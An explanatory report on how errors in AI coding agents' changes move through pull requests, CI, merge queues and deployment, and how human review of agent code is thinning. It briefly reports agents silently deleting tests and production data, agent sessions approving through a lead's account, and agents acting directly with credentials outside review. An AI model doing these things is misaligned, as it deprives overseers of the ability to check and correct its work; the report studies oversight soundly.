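# How mistakes by AI coding agents move through software delivery before review catches them

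## From a code change to a running system

An AI coding agent is a system that plans, writes, runs and submits changes to software with little or no step-by-step direction from a person. Its changes normally reach users through a delivery pipeline, a series of automatic tests, approvals and release steps that ends with a new version running on the company's servers, or "in production". Code review, in which a person reads a change before it goes in, used to keep pace with the writing. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) attributes this to the fact that a senior engineer happened to read code faster than a junior one could write it. People still read at the same speed, but an agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph, and some companies release finished changes to users within minutes.

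The volume of code changes is also growing. According to *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (GitLab, 2026), the code-hosting company's customers uploaded code 50% more often than a year earlier, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now merges more than 30,000 changes a day.

### The refund task

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to add partial refunds to an online shop, so that a customer who returns one of three items gets money back for only that item. The shop requires that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid, so a customer who paid $80 and has had $30 back can get at most $50 more. A condition like this, which the business needs to hold at all times, is called a business-rule invariant. The request to the agent might not mention it.

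### From the request to the merge

The work begins with an agent session, which is one run of the agent on one task. The agent starts with the request and the repository, the shared store of the project's code and its history. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the company's agent usually researches the repository, makes a plan and changes the code on a branch (a separate line of work that leaves the main version alone). It can revise the result before asking for a review. The agent makes nearly all the decisions at this stage. It may test its own work, and the person who launched it can stop it, but the change doesn't have to pass any outside check yet.

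The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes with a description and a line-by-line comparison of old and new code, called the diff. Anyone with sufficient access to the repository can open one, even before the work is finished. A user can tell GitHub's Copilot agent to open the pull request at once. Copilot then keeps adding changes and names the user as reviewer when it has finished. At some companies, agents already account for most pull requests. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined twelve weeks of records at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji leads a three-person engineering team, and linked 657 of 786 merged pull requests to agents.

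A new pull request starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each change. In an example from GitHub's documentation, a fresh machine copies the code, installs its dependencies, builds the program and runs its tests, once for each of three versions of the underlying platform. The team can mark some of these tests and scans as required checks, and GitHub automatically blocks the merge until every required check returns an accepted result. A check that fails or never starts blocks the merge, but Manji notes that GitHub accepts one reported as skipped.

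Only required checks can block a merge. By October, Bashi AI required a single check, which covered static analysis (inspecting code without running it), the test suite and a trial of database changes. Other jobs ran alongside it but could not block a merge, and a test of which database rows each user may see ran only after the merge. A green tick on the refund change would therefore mean only that it passed the required check, which may not test the refund rule.

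The change then goes to a reviewer, who gets the diff, the description and the check results, and can comment, ask for changes or approve. If the repository requires approvals, one from the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so another reviewer has to approve.

In the largest repository at Vercel, a web-hosting company, changes took 29 hours on average to go from ready-for-review to merge, according to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that an AI reviewer takes around 20 minutes on average.

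A person has traditionally made the decision at this step, but that may no longer be the case. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to count Copilot's approval towards the required number of approvals, though GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes this option as off by default. An approval from a person's account also doesn't prove that the person made the decision. At Bashi, AI agent sessions submitted approvals through the technical lead's account, and the platform recorded which account had approved but not who had decided.

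The merge adds the change to the shared main version of the code. An engineer, a script or an agent can start the merge. Once Bashi AI enforced its rules throughout, a script waited for the required check to finish, and the merge followed a median of one minute later.

Busy projects often put a merge queue in front of this step, because two changes can each pass their tests alone and fail together. Under the procedure in GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, someone with write access would add the refund change to the queue, where a change to currency rounding might already be waiting. The queue builds a temporary copy that contains the latest main version, the rounding change and the refund change, and runs the required checks on the combination. If the rounding change fails its own run, the queue drops it, rebuilds the copy without it and tests the refund change again. The queue also drops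 a change after a timeout or a conflict with the main version. Everything after someone adds the change is automatic, so the combination that joins the main version has passed the checks, but possibly no person has read it as a whole.

Not every pipeline keeps to this order. Anthropic, as Manji notes, moved its automated testing to after the merge and before deployment.

### From the merge to the users

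Deployment puts merged code on the machines that serve customers. Under continuous deployment (CD), this happens automatically after each merge unless the build or a release check fails. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, releases hundreds of times a day, and its *AI is approving our pull requests* gives an average of 12 minutes from merge to production. Bashi AI also deploys automatically, but only from a separate production branch, which received five releases in twelve weeks. A mistake merged at Bashi AI could therefore wait weeks before reaching customers, and somebody might find it in the meantime.

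A company can also slow the last steps on purpose. In a canary release, it sends a small share of traffic to the new version first and increases that share only if measurements such as error rates stay normal. Software can check these measurements against limits that people set. A feature flag is a switch that turns new behaviour on or off without a new deployment, so the refund code could be in production for days before someone turns it on for customers.

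Anthropic relied on flags in August 2026, when its engineers spent two weeks using an AI model to make the Claude apps faster. The model found the bottlenecks and wrote the fixes. According to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026), people approved every change, the team added nearly 200 flags, and the riskiest changes went to employees first. The team reports no customer-facing incidents or rollbacks from more than 3,000 merges.

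Once a change is live, the remaining check is monitoring, the automatic measurement of the running system, with alarms for numbers that leave their normal range. In the Anthropic sprint, the model watched each deployment. Intercom expects the engineer who ships a change to watch it go live. In both cases, someone must have chosen the right thing to measure. The sprint was about speed, and a count of processor instructions quickly shows whether code has become slower. Measuring speed would not reveal a mistake such as an excessive refund, because it doesn't slow the server.

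When an alarm or a complaint reveals a fault, a rollback returns the running system to an earlier version. A person can order it, or a release system can trigger it when a measurement crosses a limit. A revert is a new change that undoes an earlier one in the shared code, and it normally has to pass through the pipeline too. Neither a rollback nor a revert recovers money the shop has already paid out.

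### Four intervals

How quickly a mistake moves through the pipeline and how long it stays in the running system depend on four intervals: from opening the pull request to merging it, from merge to full deployment, from deployment to detection, and from detection to repair.

The time between opening a pull request and merging it varies widely. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined agent pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 in public repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). Of those that merged, 57.7% did so within six minutes of creation, whereas those that drew a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours. For performance improvements, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reported median merge times of under two minutes for agents and 2.65 hours for people. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*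 (2026), which covers agents' pull requests more broadly, found a negligible overall difference in merge time between agents and people. Pooled comparisons like that one can hide the split Russo found between changes that merge almost immediately and changes that receive a review or comment first.

Even when a pull request merges in six minutes, the developer may have read the change in the agent's own window before the pull request existed. Russo's records do not show whether a person or a bot merged the change, and the data are more than a year old. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that by early 2026 the share of agent pull requests merged without human review had fallen towards the level for human-written ones. They warn, however, that findings of this sort can reverse under other defensible ways of counting.

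Two companies report longer waits. At Vercel the average is 10.9 hours, even though an agent now reviews and merges 58% of pull requests by itself. At Bashi AI the median rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours when the team began working under its approval rule, but the test setup changed in the same weeks and a backlog built up, so Manji does not attribute the increase to the rule. The measure is also imprecise because it starts when the pull request opens, so if an agent opens one early, the wait includes much of the time it spends writing the code.

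Intercom's 12-minute figure measures the second interval. If a company uses a canary release or a feature flag, that interval ends only when the last users get the new behaviour, which may be days later.

The third is the hardest to measure, partly because the standard metrics do not isolate it. Harvey's *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* gives the definitions used by DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery. Change lead time is the time from when a developer commits a change (records it in the code's history) to when it is deployed in production. Failed deployment recovery time is the time it takes to recover from a deployment that needs immediate intervention. The change failure rate is the share of deployments that need such intervention, typically a rollback or a quick repair. If a deployment overpays refunds for three weeks before anyone notices, it looks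 like a success in all of these metrics until then.

The evidence on the fourth interval comes from CircleCI, which sells CI services. Its *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports that AI-driven changes break more often and take teams longer to fix. The analysis covers more than 28 million CI workflows, according to CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026), so it probably captures broken builds better than faults that customers ran into. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, similarly found that AI adoption was associated with both more changes delivered and less stable delivery.

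An escaped defect is a mistake that passes every check and reaches the running system. It has outrun review if nobody read the change before it merged, or if it reached users before anyone who could recognise the mistake had looked at it. The second can happen even when people read every line. An engineer who works on the shop's web pages might read the refund change carefully and approve it without knowing that refunds have a limit. The accountant who knows the limit does not read pull requests, and first sees the change's effect in the month-end figures.

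### Submitted code and direct action

An agent with the right credentials can bypass the pipeline. If it issues a refund through the shop's payment system or deletes rows from the live database, there is no pull request, so no required checks run and nobody reviews a diff. The first two intervals are then zero. Limits on the agent's access, a confirmation prompt or a cap on the size of each refund can still prevent the damage, and backups help afterwards.

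This is easy to confuse with a mistake in submitted code because the damage can look the same. In the foreword to the DORA report, Gene Kim lists silently deleted tests, broken functionality and deleted production data among the problems that AI use has led to. A deleted test shows up in a diff, where a reviewer can object. Production data can be lost through a faulty database change that passes review or through a direct command, and which of these happened determines which control failed. If an agent wiped a table with its own credentials, better code review would not have stopped it, and the organization needs to restrict what those credentials allow.

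## How faster code production shortens review

A pull request gives a reviewer the chance to stop a mistake, but only if they have time to read the change. Suppose the online shop has five engineers who each review code for two hours a day, or 600 minutes in total. If 10 changes arrive each day, the engineers can spend an average of 60 minutes on each one. At 40 changes a day, the average falls to 15 minutes, and at 80 it falls to 7.5.

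When people wrote all the code, review hours and the number of changes tended to grow together, because every engineer who joined to write changes could also review them. Agents increase the number of changes without adding review hours. A team of five engineers who each review for two hours a day would have to grow to 40 to give each of 80 daily changes a full hour.

One engineer with agents can already produce more code than a colleague could read. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, was completing about 250 pull requests a month, while some studies put the average at 12. If each took an hour to review, a colleague would need 250 hours a month, and a full-time job has about 160.

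### Review as a queue

The H/N calculation assumes that reviewers finish every change on the day it arrives. In practice, changes wait, and once reviewers are busy nearly all the time, the wait grows much faster than the workload. Two results from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explain why.

Under Little's law (L = λW), the average number of open changes equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average number of days each one stays open. If an average of four changes are open over 100 days, they add up to 400 days of waiting and reading. If eight changes arrive each day, those 400 days are spread over 800 changes, so each is open for half a day on average. The law holds for any queue that isn't steadily growing, whatever order the reviewers work in.

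The other result gives the time itself. Treat the whole team as a single reviewer who can handle μ changes a day. A new change finds L others ahead of it on average. Each of those needs 1/μ of a day, and so does the new change, so W = (L + 1)/μ. Replacing L with λW and solving for W gives

W = 1/(μ − λ)

or one divided by the gap between capacity and arrivals.

With 600 minutes of review time a day and an hour per review, the shop can review 10 changes a day. At 8 arrivals a day, the mean time from opening a change to finishing its review is half a day. At 9.5 arrivals, it is two days, and 19 changes are open on average, so 19% more arrivals make that time four times as long. At 12 arrivals, the backlog grows by two changes a day, so the mean time never stabilizes. After 20 working days, 40 changes are waiting, and a new one has four days of reviews ahead of it.

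The formula assumes that changes arrive at random around a steady average rate, that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, and that any reviewer can take any change. Real teams break all of these assumptions. A developer who starts ten agents before lunch creates a burst, which lengthens the wait. If agents revise their work and send it back, eight new changes a day can easily turn into 12 reviews. But if every review took exactly an hour, the mean at 8 arrivals a day would fall from 0.5 days to 0.3. And if only one engineer understands payments, the refund change waits for that engineer while others are free. The exact figures are therefore only illustrative, but in all these versions the wait rises steeply near full capacity.

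The least realistic assumption is that review capacity stays fixed, since reviewers can always raise it by reading faster. Suppose 12 changes arrive each day and reviewers cut each review from 60 minutes to 45. Capacity rises from 10 changes a day to 13.3, so the backlog no longer grows without limit and the average delay settles at three-quarters of a day. Unlike a backlog, the time cut from each review is not visible to the team.

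### Waiting, reading less and merging unread

A team that can't hire more reviewers or ask for fewer changes has to let changes wait, read each one less closely, or merge some without reading them.

Letting changes wait until someone can review them properly preserves the quality of review, but the main branch keeps changing in the meantime. In *Merge Queues Were Built for Humans. Agents Don't Wait*, Danjou, who runs a company that sells merge queues, describes the result as contention, where other changes have already been merged by the time a developer tries to merge theirs. The developer then has to update the branch and rerun the tests, and a reviewer may have to look at the change again.

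Larger changes make this worse because they touch more files and therefore conflict with more of the other work in progress. They also take longer to read. If the shop's average review grows from 60 minutes to 75, its capacity drops from 10 changes a day to 8, and a team that used to handle 8 a day with half-day waits can no longer keep up.

Evidence from Salesforce, a business software company, suggests that changes can wait longer in review and still be read hurriedly. In *Scaling Code Reviews*, Appajodu and Boyapati report that the company's code volume rose by about 30% with AI tools and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Changes took longer to get through review each quarter, but the time reviewers spent on the largest ones levelled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati take this as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging with those changes.

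That reading is plausible, though some of the largest changes may have been repetitive edits that need little thought. The post gives no figures for the delays, and it also presents Prizm, the review system Salesforce built in response. Prizm groups related edits from different files so that a reviewer can follow one idea at a time. This might make review time more useful, but the post does not measure whether reviewers catch more mistakes with Prizm.

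A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on a change of that size has 45 seconds for each of 20 files, or 0.9 seconds for each of 1,000 lines. No one can check a refund calculation at that pace, so the reviewer has to choose which parts to read.

Some teams deliberately read less of the code. Anthropic's source control team still reviews every change to its own system, but according to a passage quoted by the newsletter Second Thoughts, its members now examine what a change is meant to do instead of reading every line. This works well when an agent has misunderstood its task or designed something needlessly complicated. It is less effective against the refund mistake, because letting customers return one item out of three is a good intention. The code doesn't compare the new refund with the amount still refundable, and the reviewer would have to think to ask about that.

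In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, writes that once most developers were running several agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review code. Clinton relates this to Amdahl's law, which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If a change takes two days to write and one to review, instant writing cuts the total from three days to one. Any further gain has to come from shortening review, and merging code unread removes the wait for a person entirely.

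Anthropic now reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Several AI reviewers and automatic scans examine changes when a pull request opens, and people later inspect a sample of the automated approvals. Mistakes are harder to undo when large changes merge unread. If one line of a 1,000-line change is wrong, reverting the change also removes the 999 good lines, and by then other code may depend on them.

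### How many changes a merge queue can pass

An approved change may then wait again in the merge queue, this time for machines. Samsara (2022), which makes vehicle-tracking systems, gives an example of the collisions a queue prevents. One pull request renames a package from "original" to "final", another adds code that uses "original", and both pass CI. Once both have merged, the program no longer compiles.

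Collisions like this increase faster than the number of merges. Graphite, which sells code-review tools, models the problem by assuming that any two changes merging around the same time have a 1% chance of colliding. The model gives 0.68 collisions a day at 10 merges a day and 9.69 at 40 merges, because each change then has more others to collide with. The 1% is assumed, not measured, but the rapid growth doesn't depend on the exact value.

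A merge queue avoids these collisions but limits how fast changes can merge. If the checks take 10 minutes and the queue handles one change at a time, it can merge six an hour, or 144 a day. That can be too slow even when people write the code. Samsara introduced a merge queue in 2019 and soon dropped it because merging took too long.

Batching raises the limit by testing several changes in one run. If nothing fails, batches of ten allow 1,440 merges a day. When a batch does fail, the queue has to find out which change is to blame. Suppose it retests every change in the failed batch separately. With b changes in a batch and a share p of changes that fail, the average number of runs per change is

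1/b + 1 − (1 − p)^b

The first term is each change's share of the batch run. The rest is the probability that the batch contains at least one bad change, in which case every change in it needs a run of its own. Dividing 144 by this number gives the changes the queue can process in a day, including the ones it rejects:

| Share of changes that fail | One at a time | Batches of 10 | Batches of 50 |
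|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 144 | 1,440 | 7,200 |
| 2% | 144 | 509 | 220 |
| 5% | 144 | 287 | 153 |
| 10% | 144 | 192 | 142 |

At a 2% failure rate, batches of 50 do worse than batches of 10 because nearly two-thirds of the larger batches contain a bad change. A queue can save runs by bisection, which means splitting a failed batch in half, testing each half and repeating until it finds the bad change. Even with bisection, large batches help only when almost every change passes.

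The programmer Steve Yegge ran into this limit with about forty agents working on an online game. Danjou reports in *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing* that the agents produced about 175 commits a day, and sometimes 250. Yegge's builds took half an hour, so batches of ten could have merged 480 commits a day if no batch had failed. The queue still grew to 166, probably because failed batches and bisection used up the remaining capacity.

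Yegge then stopped testing before the merge. He merged 120 to 150 commits into the main version at once and had agents repair whatever broke. Danjou accepts that testing and merging one change at a time can't keep up with this volume, but objects that Yegge's method makes repairs harder. By the time a test fails, the agent that wrote the faulty change has finished its session, and another agent has to work out from scratch what the change was for.

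Testing changes in parallel can also raise the limit. *Bypassing Large Diffs in SubmitQueue* explains that Uber's queue tests a change before the changes ahead of it have passed or failed. For example, it can test the refund change both with and without the rounding change ahead of it, then use whichever result applies. This lets Uber merge thousands of commits a day, but it takes a lot of computing because the number of possible combinations doubles with each change ahead.

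Large changes also cause trouble because they take longer to build and test, and delay the changes behind them. Uber found that faster builds helped only to an extent. It now lets other changes overtake a slow one if the tests have covered every possible outcome.

Companies well below Uber's volume face this pressure too. *Build less, merge faster* (Chepanov and Dashevskii, 2026) reports that working without a merge queue caused growing problems at Plaid, a financial-data company, once it reached hundreds of commits a day. Plaid then built one with a target of five minutes for the median change.

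A merge queue also becomes a single point of failure. mabl's *Reliable builds are the actual unlock* (2026) describes a team whose output had grown about fourfold in a quarter and that lost a day whenever its merge queue broke. Clearing the backlog can take much longer than the outage itself. If a queue can pass 144 changes a day and normally receives 120, one lost day leaves 120 waiting. With room for only 24 extra changes a day, the queue needs five days to catch up.

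### Why Anthropic tests after the merge

In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day on average in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure seems to describe the busiest day. Willison (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, describes Anthropic's chart as showing about 17,000 merges a day in early September, or one about every five seconds, and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September, or one about every three seconds.

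An ordinary merge queue can't work at this speed. By Little's law, if checks take 10 minutes and a change merges every 2.9 seconds, about 208 changes are in testing at any moment. By the time one passes, about 208 others have merged into the main version, so the test result applies to an outdated version. An ordinary queue avoids this with a lock that lets only one change update the main version at a time. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, Anthropic concluded that such a lock doesn't work when thousands of changes merge in parallel. The company instead concentrates on automated tests after the merge and before deployment, and Claude fixes the conflicts that result.

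An advantage of this arrangement is that one test run can cover hundreds of merged changes in the combination users will get, instead of testing each change against a main version that is about to be replaced. But when the run fails, a person or a tool has to find the cause among those hundreds of changes.

People would also struggle to read every change at this volume. At 15 minutes each, reading 30,000 changes a day would take 7,500 hours, or the full working day of more than 900 people.

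In the shop's original pipeline, merged code has passed the required checks in combination with everything merged before it. At Anthropic's speed, testing happens after the merge, so the main version can contain mistakes that haven't yet been tested for, and the tests before deployment become the last automatic check.

Meanwhile, other agents start their work from that version. If it contains the refund mistake, an agent asked to add refunds as store credit might call the same faulty function. Whoever fixes the original change then also has to check everything built on it.

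The new order also gives a person time to intervene after the merge but before customers see the change. How useful that is depends on the release schedule. If the shop released once a week, the accountant could try some refunds on a test version and notice that a customer can get back more than they paid. If the code goes live 12 minutes after the merge, as at Intercom, the accountant won't have time. Running the tests later also doesn't make them more likely to include the refund limit.

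Automated testing has had trouble keeping up as well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of CI jobs rose 25-fold in six months, and that engineers patched the company's test selection service three times before they found a lasting solution. Such a service saves computing by running only the tests that a change could affect. If it misses a connection between currency rounding and refunds, for example, a change to the rounding code can go through without the refund tests running.

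### Pressure at other companies

Few companies merge code at close to Anthropic's rate, but broader data also suggest that changes are piling up before they are merged. CircleCI's 2026 report on software delivery found that throughput, measured in CI runs, rose 59%. The growth was on feature branches, where changes are still in progress. On the main branch, the median team's throughput fell 7%.

The fall would be expected if teams were starting more work than they could review and merge. Batching could also explain part of it, since one run on the main branch may now cover several merges. The 59% rise in runs is harder to interpret. An agent that uploads five attempts at the same change can trigger five runs, so the number of finished changes may not have risen as much.

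GitLab reports that merge queues are under growing pressure and that its customers created 40% more CI/CD pipelines over the past year, compared with the 50% rise in code uploads. These figures cover the whole platform, so new customers may account for some of the growth, and they measure activity rather than waiting time. GitLab and Salesforce both published their figures while presenting products designed for this problem. CircleCI's figures are the most informative of the three because they separate work in progress from work that reached the main version.

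### Smaller and more frequent releases

Many engineers would object that more changes can make software safer. A common view is that teams should release small changes often instead of saving them for a large release.

The H/N calculation leaves this out because it counts changes regardless of size. If the shop splits a 1,000-line change into ten 100-line changes, the review minutes per change fall by a factor of ten, but the minutes per line stay the same. Each smaller change is easier to understand. When one causes a fault, an engineer has 100 lines to search and can revert them without touching the other 900.

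Intercom's experience gives some support for this. According to Clinton, the company approves 19% of its pull requests automatically, and its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35%, or about two-thirds per deployment. This shows that faster delivery can coincide with less downtime, but not that the frequent releases caused the improvement. Downtime also doesn't capture a mistake like the refund one, since the shop stays online while it overpays.

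Small releases help reviewers if agents deliver the same amount of code in smaller pieces. If agents deliver much more code, the risk per change has to fall enough to offset the added volume. Suppose a team goes from 10 changes a day to 80 and the share containing a serious mistake drops from 4% to 1%. The number of serious mistakes still doubles, from 0.4 a day to 0.8. At Salesforce, the volume of code rose and individual pull requests got larger rather than smaller.

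Each piece also has to make sense on its own. An agent could deliver partial refunds as five small pull requests: a new database column, the calculation, a button, an email to the customer and a report. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with any of them even though none limits total refunds, so someone still has to review all five together.

Small releases help most when a fault shows up quickly and a revert undoes the damage, as is often the case with a crash. But if 80 changes go live every working day and the shop overpays refunds for three weeks before the accountant notices, the engineers have 1,200 changes to search, and reverting the faulty one won't recover the money.

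Finally, the team needs good records and a pipeline with spare capacity. DORA's *Version control* reports that comprehensive use of version control, which records every change and who made it, predicts continuous delivery. It also finds that strong version control practices increase the benefits of AI for individual effectiveness and team performance. With this history, an engineer can find the faulty change and prepare a revert. But if the merge queue processes one change at a time and each takes 10 minutes to check, a revert with 100 changes ahead of it waits nearly 17 hours unless the team lets it go first.

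## How people review and approve agent-written changes

Reviewers who are short of time must choose what to read, and GitHub's records show only part of that choice. They list who commented on a pull request, who approved it and when it merged, but not whether anyone read the code. An approval without comments looks the same whether the reviewer studied the code for an hour or didn't read it. Most studies of how people review agents' work rely on these records, so they measure attention only indirectly.

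### How many changes get a human review

Agarwal and colleagues sampled 3,000 public repositories that contained both agent-written and human-written pull requests, and retrieved the history of 2,860 of them up to February 2026. In May 2025, the median agent pull request merged about 20 minutes after it opened, compared with about five hours for human ones. By early 2026, the medians had risen to two to three hours for agents and about eight hours for humans, so ag

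 pull requests still merged roughly three times as fast. Half of the agent pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38% of human ones.

The share of merged agent pull requests that had no human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026. For pull requests written by people, it stayed at about 14% throughout. Teams may have merged agents' changes on trust at first, then started treating them like anyone else's.

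The same paper also gives less encouraging averages, with 34.5% of agent pull requests and 30.5% of human ones merged without human review. These averages cover the whole period, including the months when most agent changes went unreviewed, and they give every project the same weight. Suppose one project merges 100 agent changes, 10 of them unreviewed, and another merges two, both unreviewed. Pooling the changes gives 12 out of 102, or about 12%, while averaging the two projects' rates, 10% and 100%, gives 55%. The pooled figure is better for estimating how much unreviewed code merges, and the average across projects is better for comparing how teams work. Even that average can mislead, because a minority of projects accounts for most unreviewed merges, and the median project had almost none in any month.

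Those projects seem to choose which changes to merge without human review. Among agents' pull requests, 69% of test changes merged without human review, compared with 41% of refactorings (changes to the structure of code that should not alter what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human pull requests, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that teams sort agents' changes by perceived risk. That makes sense for many changes, but tests are riskier than they look because the required checks depend on them. If an agent writes a test that passes only when a second refund of $60 succeeds on the $80 order, the check will fail when someone later fixes the refund limit.

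It is harder to establish how often a second person looked at the code, because an agent's change has no obvious human author. Agarwal and colleagues recorded which people took part in each discussion and averaged the shares across projects:

| People in the discussion | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
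| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who launched the agent counts as the author, only the bottom two rows are independent reviews. They add up to 25.4% for agent pull requests and 48.0% for human ones, so agent pull requests are independently reviewed about half as often. If the agent counts as the author, the person who launched it is an independent reviewer, and the figure for agent pull requests rises to 65.5%, above the figure for human ones.

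For a mistake like the refund one, it makes more sense to count the person who requested the change as its author. Someone who asked for partial refunds without mentioning the limit is unlikely to think of the limit when checking the result, but a colleague might.

### Human and automated reviewers

A recorded review can be entirely automated. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset, in repositories with at least 100 stars. It found that 61% had no recorded review. Narrowing the sample to compare agent and human work within the same repositories left 9,616 agent pull requests, of which 71% had a review. Among those reviewed, 58% had only automated reviewers, 34% had both people and AI reviewers, and 8% had only people.

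The overall review rate is much lower because review practices vary between repositories. Outside the group that Duma and colleagues used for the comparison, only about 26% of agent pull requests had a recorded review.

People took part in agent pull requests about as often as in human ones in the same repositories (30% and 31%), but they left different kinds of comments. On agents' changes, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2% on human changes. A reviewer can give an instruction either after reading the change carefully or instead of doing so. For example, they can tell an agent to make a failing refund test pass without working out whether the test or the code is wrong.

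The counts are also only a rough measure of whether people read the changes. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it silently, and they count a bare "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that 71.5% of the same 33,596 pull requests had merged. Only 39% had a recorded review, so at least 32% of all the pull requests merged without one. Receiving a review was the strongest predictor of merging, but reviewers may spend their time on changes that already look promising, so this doesn't show that reviews improved the code.

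Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 of the discussions closely. Of the 30 changes that did not merge, ten failed because of a disagreement about design, seven because the solution was incomplete, and only two because the code was incorrect or did not pass its automatic checks. In this small sample, reviewers rarely rejected a change because they had found that it produced a wrong result.

### Whether reviewers become less careful

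Reviewers might also change their habits as they see more agent-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025 by 400 people in AIDev, each of whom had reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first tenth and the last tenth, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time between a pull request opening and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

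Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect less and less as they keep having good experiences. In the same repositories, approvals of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The rise in approvals of agent pull requests was also more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date. A growing backlog would explain the longer waits.

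Agents may instead have improved, which Yu and colleagues can't rule out because they had no measure of code quality. If a reviewer comments on a change twice and then approves it, one review in three is an approval. If the agent gets everything right after the first comment, the share rises to one in two. Comments per review can fall for the same reason, even if reviewers are just as attentive. Reviewer experience is also hard to separate from date, since a person's tenth review always comes after their first.

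Some evidence suggests that the extra approvals were at least partly justified. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compares 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from humans, all in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human changes to introduce bugs, or less likely. But the comparison can include only bugs that someone has since found.

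Habituation and the trend Agarwal and colleagues found could both be real, although they describe their trend as the opposite of habituation. They measured how many changes got any human review, while Yu and colleagues measured what happened in each review. A team could go from reviewing half of its agents' changes to nearly all of them while giving each less attention, as one would expect if review hours stayed fixed. The two studies overlap only from May to July 2025, and both end before GitHub began counting approvals from AI reviewers.

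### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

The refund mistake could easily get through this way. Suppose the agent describes the change clearly and its tests pass. An AI reviewer asks for a better variable name, the agent supplies one, and the reviewer has no further comments. A person who opens the pull request now sees several signs that the change is sound, but none of them relates to the refund limit.

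Automation bias also reduces how many more mistakes a second reviewer catches. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 60 of 100 mistakes, and a person reading the code independently would catch half of the other 40, for a total of 80. If the person only checks whether the AI reviewer's comments are right, the total stays at 60, even though the record shows two reviews.

Practitioners describe a similar effect in the 3,100 blog posts and forum threads about code review that Agarwal and colleagues analysed alongside their GitHub data. A recurring claim is that agents write clean, conventional code, which makes reviewers less suspicious of it. Another is that nobody can explain why an agent's code is written the way it is, so reviewers have to work out the intention themselves. Agarwal and colleagues offer these claims as hypotheses for others to test.

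Other evidence suggests that reviewers are wary of agents. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Respondents did not reject agent-written changes outright, but wanted a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, testing beyond CI and someone to maintain the code after it merged. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. This suggests that reviewers do not simply approve whatever an agent sends. However, 77.8% of the survey's respondents had more pull requests to review than before, so they may not have time to apply the standards they describe.

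None of these studies tests automation bias directly. Researchers could plant the refund mistake in a change, show the change to some reviewers with an AI reviewer's approval and to others without it, and compare how often each group catches the mistake.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in a tianpan.co (2026) post on approval fatigue, requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. An agent that adds refunds to an online shop would probably not count as high-risk. The post also suggests warning signs that any team can look for, such as approvals that take the same few seconds whatever the change, or a rejection rate near zero. A low rejection rate can also mean that the changes are good, so reading time is probably the better sign. Teams would have to measure it separately, because GitHub's timestamps combine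 reading with waiting.

### Checking an agent's work before submitting it

For many agent-written changes, the only human check comes from the person who launched the agent. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 people, most of them software engineers, in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Of the respondents, 96% distrusted AI-generated code, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

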